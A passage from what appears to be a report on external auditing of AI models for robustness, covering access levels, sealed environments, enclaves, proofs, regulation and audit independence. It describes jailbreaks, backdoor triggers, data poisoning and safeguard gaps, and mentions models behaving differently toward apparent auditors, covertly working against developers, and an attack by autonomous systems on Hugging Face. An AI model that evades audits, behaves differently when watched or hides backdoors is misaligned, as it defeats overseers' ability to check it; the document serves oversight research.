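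O'Neil's auditor also has more access than the term "black-box" suggests, because the company supplies the historical records, sometimes because a regulator insists. Casper and colleagues would count data about a system's deployment as outside-the-box access. A researcher with only a public interface couldn't carry out the audit O'Neil describes.

Casper and colleagues also object that a black-box tester can't examine the parts of a system separately, such as a filter and the model behind it. O'Neil accepts this but doesn't see it as a flaw, because an auditor's job is to decide whether something is going wrong, not where. That is a fair answer if the question is whether the finished product refuses dangerous requests today. But in SecureBio's test, the finished product passed with a layer missing, and the gap would have become visible only after an attacker had beaten the other layer.

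Another objection to black-box testing is that its results can mislead. They depend on which inputs the tester chose, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the model to pass it. A system may also pass a statistical test for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased. O'Neil replies that the reasoning doesn't matter as long as the system consistently passes a good set of tests.

A tester without the trigger will see a backdoored model pass as consistently as a clean one. O'Neil's standard of consistency is sensible when the inputs in use will resemble those in the test, but they won't once an attacker can choose them.

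Casper and colleagues also point out that explanations of a model's decisions are unreliable if they are based only on its inputs and outputs. O'Neil agrees, but considers nearly all explanations of algorithms nonsense and would rather test for harm. Unreliable explanations hardly matter for robustness, because a working attack is convincing even if no one can explain it.

The last objection is that black-box tests give little help with repairs. O'Neil regards repairs as somebody else's job, and warns that an auditor who is paid to fix problems has a reason to find fixable ones. That conflict of interest is real, but an auditor can describe a weakness in detail without being paid to repair it. Anthropic redesigned its safeguards because the institutes had exposed a class of weaknesses, and the institutes' access to the design documents probably helped them do so.

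With black-box access, an outside tester can measure how often a product fails on ordinary inputs, check whether it resists a list of known attacks, and refute a claim of robustness by finding a single attack that works. These tests cannot rule out a backdoor or show that the model would withstand someone who has stolen or downloaded the weights.

The hardest case is a chatbot that attackers can reach only through its public interface. An outside tester may need more access than the attackers have, because there may be thousands of attackers with months to try, while the tester may get a few weeks before release. Casper and colleagues recommend white-box audits even for systems that the public can use only as a black box. For language models, the experience of Nasr and colleagues and of AISI suggests that the most useful additions may be details of the safeguards and live feedback from them,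 which a company can provide without sharing the weights.

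## What an external auditor needs and how it can be given safely

An outside auditor's access agreement must specify what the auditor may do with the model, what the developer will disclose about it, and how long the auditor has. Two proposals from January 2026 provide a vocabulary for these agreements.

### Three levels of access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Each level includes everything in the one below it. They intended the levels for tests of dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons, but most of the access they list also matters for testing robustness.

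| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries before release, versions from different stages of training, a version without safety training, the model's written reasoning, a switch for the safety classifiers | Fine-tuning on the auditor's data, control over how the model picks tokens, output probabilities, classifier responses | Activations and gradients, fine-tuning with any loss function, direct access to the classifiers |
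| Training data | Topics included and left out | – | A detailed breakdown of the contents and how the developer selected them |
| Developer's own tests | Statements about the results, including conflicting ones | A detailed description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safeguards | A list, their design and their measured performance | – | Filter thresholds and safety training data |
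| Time | At least 20 business days | – | More than 20 business days |

AL1 counts as black-box access, but it is far more than an ordinary customer gets. It would have been enough to find the missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra, because SecureBio only had to switch off the classifiers. At least one company had already provided each item in AL2, and Charnock and colleagues consider that level within reach for all the leading companies. AL3 was still an experiment when they wrote, because they knew of no outside evaluator who had received white-box access to a closed model.

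The levels have two gaps for someone testing robustness. Even AL3 provides only a description of the training data. Controlled searches of the datasets are in the paper's longer list of possible disclosures but not in any of the three levels, so an auditor looking for poisoned documents would have to request them separately. AL3 lists activations and gradients but not the weights, which Khilar's method needs.

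### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* uses a different scale, with four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4) that describe how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions about a company. The cost estimates are very rough, and the dates are forecasts from January 2026.

| Level | Length | Typical access | What the auditor can still miss | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
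| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, output scores, classifiers on or off | Anything the company misstates | $300,000–600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2 | Months | Grey-box access, parts of the training data and logs, staff interviews | Problems outside the samples, deliberate concealment | $1 million or more | 2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box access, training data, continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year | Early 2027 at best |
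| AAL-4 | Continuous | All of this plus inspections of the hardware | Unknown ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year | Late 2027 at best |

An AAL-2 audit can help against poisoned documents from outsiders, because the company has no reason to hide them. Only AAL-3 and AAL-4 are meant to catch a company that planted a backdoor itself. They call for tamper-resistant records of how the company trained the model, which could expose a backdoor that no scan of the weights can find.

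### Matching the access to the question

Few audits need everything on these lists. The table shows the least access an auditor needs to answer each of five common questions about robustness, based on the experiments so far.

| Question | Least access | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does a chatbot resist jailbreaks? | Queries to the finished product | The exact policy wording, and versions with each safeguard switched off |
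| Do patches fool an image model? | Gradients with respect to the pixels | Ordinary images and the label an attacker would want |
| How badly can a defence fail? | Gradients through the model and the defence together | The defence code |
| Does the model have an unknown backdoor? | Output probabilities for a first check, weights and activations for a thorough one | A trusted base model and an idea of which behaviours matter |
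| Did somebody poison the training data? | The data, in a form the auditor can search | The source of each part, and the means to train test models |

An auditor may need more than gradients to test a defence. PAD, the patch defence with a large segmentation model, resisted adaptive attacks partly because useful gradients were hard to compute through it. An auditor with the code can replace the step that causes this difficulty with a smooth approximation when calculating gradients, then test the finished patch on the real defence. An interface that returns only the real defence's gradients doesn't allow this.

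A developer may offer one kind of access in place of another. Charnock and colleagues argue that this often fails. For example, they expect black-box testers to struggle with backdoors even when they have the full training data. That seems too strong for poison that a reader would notice. An auditor who finds 250 documents that turn into gibberish after the same phrase needs only a few queries to confirm the backdoor. The argument is more convincing for poison that looks harmless, like the number lists of Clarke and colleagues.

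Companies also often run several models behind one product and route different requests to different models. *Frontier AI Auditing* includes the routing rules in its list of 37 kinds of access and information. Without these rules, an auditor could spend weeks attacking a model that few users reach.

### Time, queries and the developer's own results

Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. SecureBio had about 16 business days with GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. In a few days, an auditor can run existing tests but has little time to design new ones. New tests matter a lot for robustness because the attacks that broke most of the 12 defences in the study by Nasr and colleagues were adapted to each defence. During a longer test, however, the developer may keep changing the model, so the auditor also needs the right to repeat key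 tests on the final version.

Query limits can rule out a test. If an interface allows 60 requests a minute, an auditor running queries day and night for four weeks could send only about 2.4 million.

- Checking PatchCleanser's certificates on 2,000 traffic signs takes 1.3 million classifications, which fits.
- Ranking 24,000 candidate triggers, as Hughes and colleagues did, takes 3.6 million queries, which doesn't.
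- Checking randomised smoothing on 500 pictures takes 50 million classifications, or about 19 months.

An agreement should therefore state a number of queries, not just a number of days.

The auditor also needs the developer's own results, including the attacks that failed. Developers sometimes offer only a statement about those results. OpenAI, for example, once assured METR that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such a statement is better than nothing, but an auditor can't learn from it which attacks nearly worked.

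An auditor can check for selective reporting by repeating some of the internal tests. If a developer ran 20 evaluations and misreported two, an auditor who repeats five at random has a 45% chance of catching at least one. Repeating ten raises this to 76%.

It may be best for an auditor to run a first round of independent attacks before reading the developer's results. An auditor who starts from the developer's notes may repeat the developer's ideas and so miss the kind of jailbreak that AISI found and OpenAI's own search didn't.

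### What the developer risks

The most serious objection to deeper access is that someone could steal the weights. Anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, and the developer can't get that copy back. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies. Tlaie and Farrell's list of threats to remote evaluations includes both foreign intelligence services and an evaluator who stores a password carelessly.

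An auditor that works for several companies may unintentionally carry trade secrets from one to another. Even output probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, such as the size of its layers.

An audit produces material that would be useful to attackers, such as a list of working jailbreaks or a dataset that can be used to remove a model's refusals. The version of the model without safeguards is the most useful to the auditor, but it would also do the most harm if it leaked.

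An audit also costs money, requires the developer to assign staff to supervise the auditor, and may delay a release. For a leading AI company, the cost is a weak objection. At an assumed $2 an hour, the 700,000 GPU hours that OpenAI used to search for universal jailbreaks would cost $1.4 million, more than twice the top estimate for an AAL-1 audit. For a small supplier of traffic-sign models, a $300,000 audit could cost more than training the model did, so a narrower test makes more sense.

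Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks with methods from other industries. Developers can set accounts to expire automatically, show auditors only what their task requires, and have a single contact person handle requests. Confidentiality agreements help protect trade secrets, but they do little once somebody has copied the weights, so technical safeguards matter more for weights.

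### Returning gradients but not weights

A developer can give an auditor gradients through an interface while keeping the weights on its own servers. In a patch test, the auditor sends images containing a trial patch and specifies the label an attacker would want the model to output. The server returns the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and the auditor uses it to adjust the patch for the next round.

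The interface also lets the auditor run trigger inversion on image models and gradient searches for jailbreaks. If the server runs the defence too, the auditor can attack the model and the defence together. The auditor can't use the interface to analyse the weights or search the training data.

Gradients can give away more than they seem to. Take the simplest possible model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results:

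f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

In a linear model, the gradient with respect to the pixels is the list of weights (w₁, w₂, …, wₙ), so a single gradient query reveals the whole model. In a deep network, each gradient mixes the weights of many layers, so the weights are much harder to recover. But Charnock and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered some internal parameters.

A cap on the amount of data doesn't solve this for small models, because any cap low enough to guarantee that the weights can't leak would also stop the test. Pintor and colleagues used 20 images and 5,000 rounds for their patches, or up to 100,000 gradients. Each gradient for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, so the total could reach 15 billion, while a ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights.

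The developer could instead run the whole search on its own server and return only the finished patch. A 50-by-50-pixel patch contains 7,500 numbers, far too few for anyone to reconstruct the network from them.

### Running the auditor's code in a sealed environment

That is the idea behind a sealed environment, in which the auditor's program goes to the model and only a small result comes out:

1. The auditor writes a program and tries it out on a public model.
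2. The developer checks the program for attempts to copy the model, then installs it on a machine with no outside connection.
3. The program runs with full access to the weights.
4. The developer checks the size and format of the result and releases it.

NIST tested backdoor detectors in much the same way.

In a sealed environment, an auditor can run patch attacks, trigger inversion and weight analysis, and can also search the training data if the developer puts it on the machine. Limiting the size of the report that leaves the environment protects large models well. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, so a thief would need 14 million reports of 10 kilobytes to extract it.

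The method suits scans the auditor can plan in advance, but it is slow for open-ended investigation. If a scan returns the word "ledger", the auditor will want to try it in dozens of prompts, and each new idea may need another program and another check. The developer also sees the code, so it learns what the auditor is looking for and can prepare the next model for it.

### Working on the developer's premises

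Auditors who work at the developer's offices can follow up a suspicion straight away. The developer screens them, issues monitored laptops and temporary accounts, and logs which files they open. Someone checks auditors' notes before they take them out of the building. Companies planning a merger do something similar with "clean teams", whose members see both sides' confidential data but stay out of decisions where it would create a conflict of interest.

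This arrangement allows every test in the table of questions, including tests that involve training models on altered data. Tlaie and Farrell consider it the most secure format for deep access, but they don't expect it to become mandatory soon, because AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency and governments may see foreign inspectors as spies. Voluntary visits are already possible, as METR's work inside Anthropic showed.

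However, the auditors depend on the company's computers and staff, and the company can watch what they do. They may also disagree with the company about what they can publish. An auditor worried about deception would have reason to doubt results from the company's machines.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a processor. It keeps its memory encrypted, so even the owner of the machine can't read what is inside. An audit in an enclave has four steps:

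1. The auditor and the developer agree on the software that will run there.
2. The chip loads the software and signs a statement identifying it.
3. Both sides check the signature, then send in the encrypted model and the encrypted tests.
4. The enclave runs the tests and releases only the results that both sides agreed to.

The Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), describes the ideal evaluation as double-blind, meaning that the evaluator can't access the model's weights and the developer can't find out which tests the evaluator ran. An auditor could then reuse secret patches or prompts on the next model without worrying that the developer had trained against them.

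In principle, an auditor can use an enclave to run any test they can write as a program, including weight analysis, but practical experience is limited. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, has run a trial with Anthropic and AISI on enclaves in Nvidia's H100 chips, but only with small systems that weren't in commercial use. All parties still have to be online at the same time. Tlaie and Farrell wrote in 2025 that nobody knew whether enclaves could handle models with billions of weights, and warned that a highly skilled attacker might learn secrets from a chip's timing or power consumption.

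Homomorphic encryption, which computes directly on encrypted data, would remove the need to trust a chip. Tlaie and Farrell think it is far from ready for modern language models.

### Is the tested model the one in use?

A developer could submit one model for the audit and sell another, or change the model in an update a week later. Even if the weights stay the same, a looser filter or a new system prompt could invalidate the result. An audit report therefore needs to identify the whole configuration the auditor tested.

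A cryptographic hash is the simplest way to check that a model is the one the auditor tested. It turns a file into a short string, and changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different string. The auditor hashes the weights, the defence code, the system prompt and the filter settings and puts the strings in the report. Hashing a 140-gigabyte file takes minutes. A buyer who has downloaded the model can repeat the calculation and compare the strings, but someone using a chatbot can't, because the files are on the company's servers.

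Hardware attestation covers this case. The chip in the server hashes what it loads and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer built in. The user's software checks the signature and compares the hash with the one in the audit report. The user has to trust the chip maker more than the developer, which is often reasonable. *Frontier AI Auditing* includes hardware attestation among the methods for AAL-4, so by the paper's estimate it is unlikely to be ready for audits of whole companies before late 2027.

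Without either method, an auditor can send the same prompts to the tested model and the deployed one and compare the answers statistically. This should reveal an ordinary update, but it wouldn't reveal a swap for a backdoored copy.

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove a statement about its model without revealing the model:

1. The developer publishes a commitment, a string that fixes the weights but doesn't disclose them.
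2. It runs the evaluation and calculates a proof that the committed weights give these answers to these inputs.
3. The auditor checks the proof without seeing the weights.
4. Later, the developer attaches proofs under the same commitment to a random sample of its live answers.

The proofs take a long time to generate. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang presented zkLLM, which took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, a test with 1,000 prompts would take about ten days, and the leading models are probably much larger. Tlaie and Farrell say it is not yet clear how well such proofs scale to the most advanced language models.

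A valid proof also doesn't show that the test was good, and a developer could run many tests and prove only the best result. The arithmetic is another weakness, because these proofs generally work with whole numbers while a deployed model uses rounded decimals. Szász and colleagues built backdoors that depend on this kind of difference, so the deployed model could be unsafe even if the proven one is safe.

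### Methods that exist but that few developers use

The Singapore Consensus had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from leading AI companies. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers now agree that deeper access allows better outside scrutiny and that secure infrastructure can provide it. They also report that developers have put less of this infrastructure in place than is possible. The remaining work is to decide which tests need which access and to build efficient systems.

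The gap is hard to excuse for the simpler methods, because hashes, visits and sealed machines need no new science. A developer that already calculates gradients during training could also build an interface that gives auditors access to them. But developers can fairly say that enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs aren't ready for the largest models. Bengio and colleagues add that better methods won't be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them.

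### What the law requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, completed in July 2025, sets out the most detailed requirements. It is a voluntary way for companies to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part that covers the most capable models. Companies that sign it accept these rules:

- **Who tests:** qualified independent evaluators must test the model as well as the company's own staff. The company may go without them if the model is similar to one already found safe, or if it searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable.
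- **Access:** evaluators get adequate access, including activations, gradients and output scores "as appropriate", and the version with the fewest safeguards.
- **Information:** they get the system prompt, relevant training data, test sets and past results, again as appropriate.
- **Time:** at least 20 business days suits most risks and methods.
- **Secrecy of the tests:** the company may not undermine a test by storing or analysing its inputs and outputs without the evaluators' permission.
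- **After release:** an adequate number of evaluators get free access. The company may not retaliate against those who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

Much depends on the meaning of "appropriate", which the glossary in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose", whether by best practice, the state of the art or something newer. Charnock and colleagues interpret these three standards as corresponding to AL1, AL2 and AL3, but a company could argue that AL1 is enough for most models. An auditor looking for a backdoor can rightly answer that black-box queries aren't suitable for that purpose.

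Under the same chapter, companies should also protect their weights, for example by limiting how much an interface can output and by checking the background of people with access. A company could cite this to justify a query limit that makes a robustness test impossible. The Code also makes the company mainly responsible for detecting poisoned data, by checking its own training data for signs of tampering. The Code doesn't apply to traffic-sign classifiers.

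The European Commission's enforcement powers, which include demanding access to a model, were due to start on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

US state laws add much less. California's law on the most advanced models took effect on January 1, 2026, and according to KPMG, New York's will take effect on January 1, 2027. Both require developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (Cooley, 2026) notes that neither requires an independent audit. New York's legislature originally passed an audit requirement, but *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that it was dropped during negotiations in which the industry had a strong influence.

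In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require independent audits. Large developers will need one every year, from 2028 at the earliest, to check whether they comply with the law and have adequate internal controls (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). A developer might pass without the auditor attacking its model if the developer's published safety plan doesn't call for such attacks.

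In September 2026, California passed two laws about AI auditors, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). One sets criteria for independent verification organisations. The other creates a register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out the audits that law covers. Those audits, too, assess a company's controls, processes or systems for complying with state law.

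## Who chooses, pays for and publishes the evaluation

A carmaker could give an auditor the weights of its traffic-sign classifier, the training data and six months to test it, and the report could still be misleadingly good if the carmaker picked the attacks, paid the auditor and kept the right to cut findings. Access limits what an auditor can find, but whether readers should believe the report also depends on who chose the tests, paid for them and controlled what was published.

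### How a developer can shape the result

The choice of threat model can determine the result before anyone runs a test. For example, the road-sign classifier's certified accuracy of 60% holds only for a single sticker. The same model will score higher if the developer's contract specifies one sticker than if it specifies two.

With a chatbot, the choice of harmful requests has a similar effect. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how AISI tested GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. AISI's experts designed a universal jailbreak but tried it on malicious requests that OpenAI had provided. The jailbreak worked, so OpenAI gained nothing from picking the requests. If it had failed, readers wouldn't have known whether it would also have failed on other requests.

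A developer can also limit the effort behind an attack. In an AISI test of hacking ability that OpenAI cites, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. Similarly, stopping attacks on safeguards early makes the safeguards look stronger. OpenAI recommends that reports state the budget, and warns that an unrealistically large one can exaggerate the danger.

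The developer usually also supplies the model version. It could withhold a version without safeguards, like the one SecureBio needed to find the gap in GPT-6.2 Astra.

Then there is the decision to stop testing. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, all with a true robust accuracy of 60%, and tests each on 500 attacked images. By chance alone, the scores will vary with a standard deviation of

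√(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) ≈ 2.2 percentage points

The best of 20 independent scores is on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning version will score about 64%. The gain is smaller if the versions fail on the same images, as versions of one model often do. The developer can report the 64% without lying, but the winner would probably score about 60% in a single test on new images.

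Selective publication can badly mislead readers. Suppose a model has a weakness that any one auditor has a 50% chance of finding, and four auditors test it independently. The chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%, so a developer that can choose which reports to publish will nearly always have a clean one. If it has to publish all four, there is only about a 6% chance that all of them are clean.

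OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with outside assessors, who needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing. The contracts treated findings from unreleased models as confidential, and one excerpt also made the terms of the agreement confidential. An assessor who found a jailbreak in a model that OpenAI never released would therefore have needed permission to describe it.

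OpenAI says it reviews assessors' reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and several assessors, including METR, have published after such a review. Both checks are reasonable, but a company with the right to approve a report can also block its publication, and readers may never learn it existed.

### How an outside evaluator can go wrong

An auditor who wants more work from a client has a reason not to upset that client. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the result. This removes the most obvious pressure, but OpenAI still decides whom to invite next time, and even unpaid evaluators depend on the developer for access.

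Working inside the company creates another kind of dependence. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes law professor Lilian Edwards, who calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, warns that auditors who join the staff for Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who are almost friends.

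But Chiodo also says that auditors mainly need access to people, because an auditor with a million documents and nobody to ask can't get anything done. There is no easy way to give auditors that access without letting them get too close to the company. The company could rotate them every few months, but each new team would have to learn the system again.

Even a competent, independent auditor may be asked the wrong question. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

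Rushed tests tend to make a model look safer than it is, because the tester has less time to find an attack or draw out a dangerous ability. METR had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected that more effort would have produced higher scores.

External evaluators may also not know how to get a model to perform at its best. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's hacking exercises when the software around it condensed earlier material as the run got longer. A tester who doesn't know this could underestimate what an attacker could do with the model.

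The model may respond differently to auditors. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported that leading models changed their behaviour depending on who they appeared to be talking to, and tended to answer employees of AI labs more cautiously. The effects were small on average, but auditors who work from a developer's offices should check that the model doesn't mistake them for staff.

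### Test data that the developer has never seen

An outside evaluator can test a model on data kept secret from the developer, which a developer can't easily do itself. Brown, Curtis and Goodwin recommended secret test data to the US Department of Defense in 2021. A developer that knows the test data may, deliberately or not, build a model that suits the test.

The advice to keep test material secret predates today's chatbots but applies equally to them. OpenAI's playbook recommends private or newly written tasks because a model may have seen public ones in training or may find the answers online during the test. For a robustness evaluation, the secret material could be photographs of road signs, patches, jailbreak prompts or models with planted backdoors, as in NIST's sealed tests.

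An evaluator can also use secret data to find out whether a developer has trained on a public test. Suppose the evaluator writes 400 jailbreak prompts, publishes a random half and keeps the rest. A year later, a new model resists 90% of the public prompts and 70% of the secret ones. With 200 prompts in each half, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 200 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 3.9 percentage points

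A gap of 20 points is about five times that, far too large to be chance. Since the split was random, the two halves should be about equally hard. The developer most likely trained the model on the public prompts or blocked them one by one, so the 70% is the better estimate of how the model handles new attacks of this kind.

A test is hard to keep secret when the evaluator sends its prompts to the developer's servers, because the developer can store them unless it has agreed not to. OpenAI says it offers zero data retention where an assessment needs it. Secrecy also prevents other researchers from checking the test for mistakes. The evaluator can publish a hash of the data beforehand and release the data when it retires the test, so that anyone can check that the data hasn't changed since the hash was published.

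Keeping the test data secret doesn't help much against a backdoor with an arbitrary trigger, because a secret list of questions is no more likely than a public one to contain a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:".

### Promises of employee-like access

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. To make a slowdown verifiable, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to its own risk teams' and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

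OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise the same day, using the phrase "employee-like access". According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), this followed the disclosure of details about an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of evaluation groups that includes METR, responded on September 18 with an open letter. Dozens of people signed it, among them the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) lists its conditions:

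- Evaluators get the same access to systems, data, tools and offices as an internal assessor.
- They can go to the company's board.
- They are free to publish, and the company can't retaliate.
- Each company takes in several evaluators with different specialities and views.

OpenAI published its own principles on September 22. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that they name four areas for assessment, including safety cases and safeguards. OpenAI wants assessors with grey-box access to test the safeguards against jailbreaks. Under the principles, companies would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions. How far this falls short of the freedom demanded in the letter depends on what happens when an assessor refuses a redaction request.

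### Publishing a conclusion without the evidence

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (October 13, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. The companies worried that findings could reveal trade secrets. According to a summary in Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it approves reports by new evaluators, and OpenAI defended redactions as a way to protect confidential information.

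In early 2026, METR studied the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) begins with a statement that, except where the text notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions.

The second report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, came out on November 5. METR estimated from internal data that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

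Deep access let METR reach a well-informed conclusion, but readers can't check it and have to decide whether to trust METR. They have some reason to, because METR disclosed the redactions and published the unwelcome finding that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

Robustness findings are easier to confirm in private than estimates based on years of internal data, because they are much easier to pass on. An auditor who can't publish a jailbreak can give it to a second tester, who runs it and says publicly whether it works.

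### OpenAI's pilot and the dispute with Apollo Research

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on the terms the assessors published and on the passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, which tests models for deception | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
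| Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR sets its priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks, unpaid |

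Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detail about the conditions. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But it keeps editorial control, will report which requests OpenAI declined, and will send the unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

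Apollo's staff can't publish what they learn from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement. Readers can then at least learn that something is missing, which they couldn't if the contract's terms were secret.

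Critics compared the pilot with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access. Von Arx said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher OpenAI had fired, called the promise an "awkward overpromise" and said the company wanted to walk it back.

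OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to talk to employees who aren't on the approved list. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with voluntarily choosing credible partners but concludes that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's commitment, and both points seem fair.

The dispute grew in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access" and was disappointed that Apollo had gone public while the two sides were still talking (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026).

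The November announcement gave Apollo four claims to assess, including that models had not attempted subversion during internal use. Nobody can assess that claim from part of one training run, so if Meinke's description is right, Apollo's access is too limited for the assignment. But Chen's word "initial" leaves open whether OpenAI intended to widen that access later, and the talks were still going on as of December 5.

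### The White House commitments

On December 3, the White House published deadlines for the six companies that had signed its AI accord in September: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

- **By December 31, 2026:** form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls.
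- **By January 31, 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. Each company also hires its own auditor, so the auditors will depend financially on their clients, as auditors usually do.

### What these programmes cover on robustness

None of these programmes is mainly about adversarial robustness. The four assessors at OpenAI mostly study what a model does on its own, such as deceiving its developers, rather than what an attacker can make it do.

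Some of the work comes close to a search for planted triggers. OpenAI and METR have preliminarily agreed on another test of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models, after an earlier exercise in which METR looked for weak points in those systems. Apollo will examine whether strong red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) can get a model to subvert its controls, and is also due to get relevant training data. Goodfire will examine the models' internals. Apollo or Goodfire might find a planted trigger, but neither project description includes a search for one.

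The four projects don't include the jailbreak tests in OpenAI's September principles, though AISI and SecureBio have run such tests under separate arrangements. Adversarial patches don't appear at all. The White House list doesn't specify any attacks either, so a company could meet its commitment by hiring a firm to review its paperwork, without anyone attacking its models.

### The case for letting the developer test

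Developers can reasonably argue that outsiders are too slow. A developer can test after every change to a model, while an outsider usually gets a few versions over a few weeks. A developer that finds poisoned training data early can also remove it before paying for the rest of the training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) instead argues that outsiders should be present throughout development, because tests on the final version come too late to catch some serious failures.

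Developers also have more of the knowledge and equipment needed for testing. Before releasing gpt-oss, a family of open-weight models, OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious user could fine-tune them to become highly capable in areas such as biology or hacking. Few organisations outside the major labs could run such experiments, so OpenAI did the expensive fine-tuning itself and asked outsiders to review the methods and results over several weeks. It changed the final procedure in response to their comments and published its reasons for rejecting the recommendations it did not adopt.

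Such a review costs far less than repeating the work, but the reviewers have to trust the developer's account of what it ran. That was less of a problem here because anyone with enough computing power could repeat the experiment after the release, which outsiders can't do with a closed model.

The developer is also the one who can fix what a test finds, as OpenAI did with the flaws in ChatGPT Agent. A company that expects attackers to find a weakness has good reason to find it first, so it has a stronger incentive to discover weaknesses than to report them. This supports leaving much of the testing to the developer, but not the decision about what to publish.

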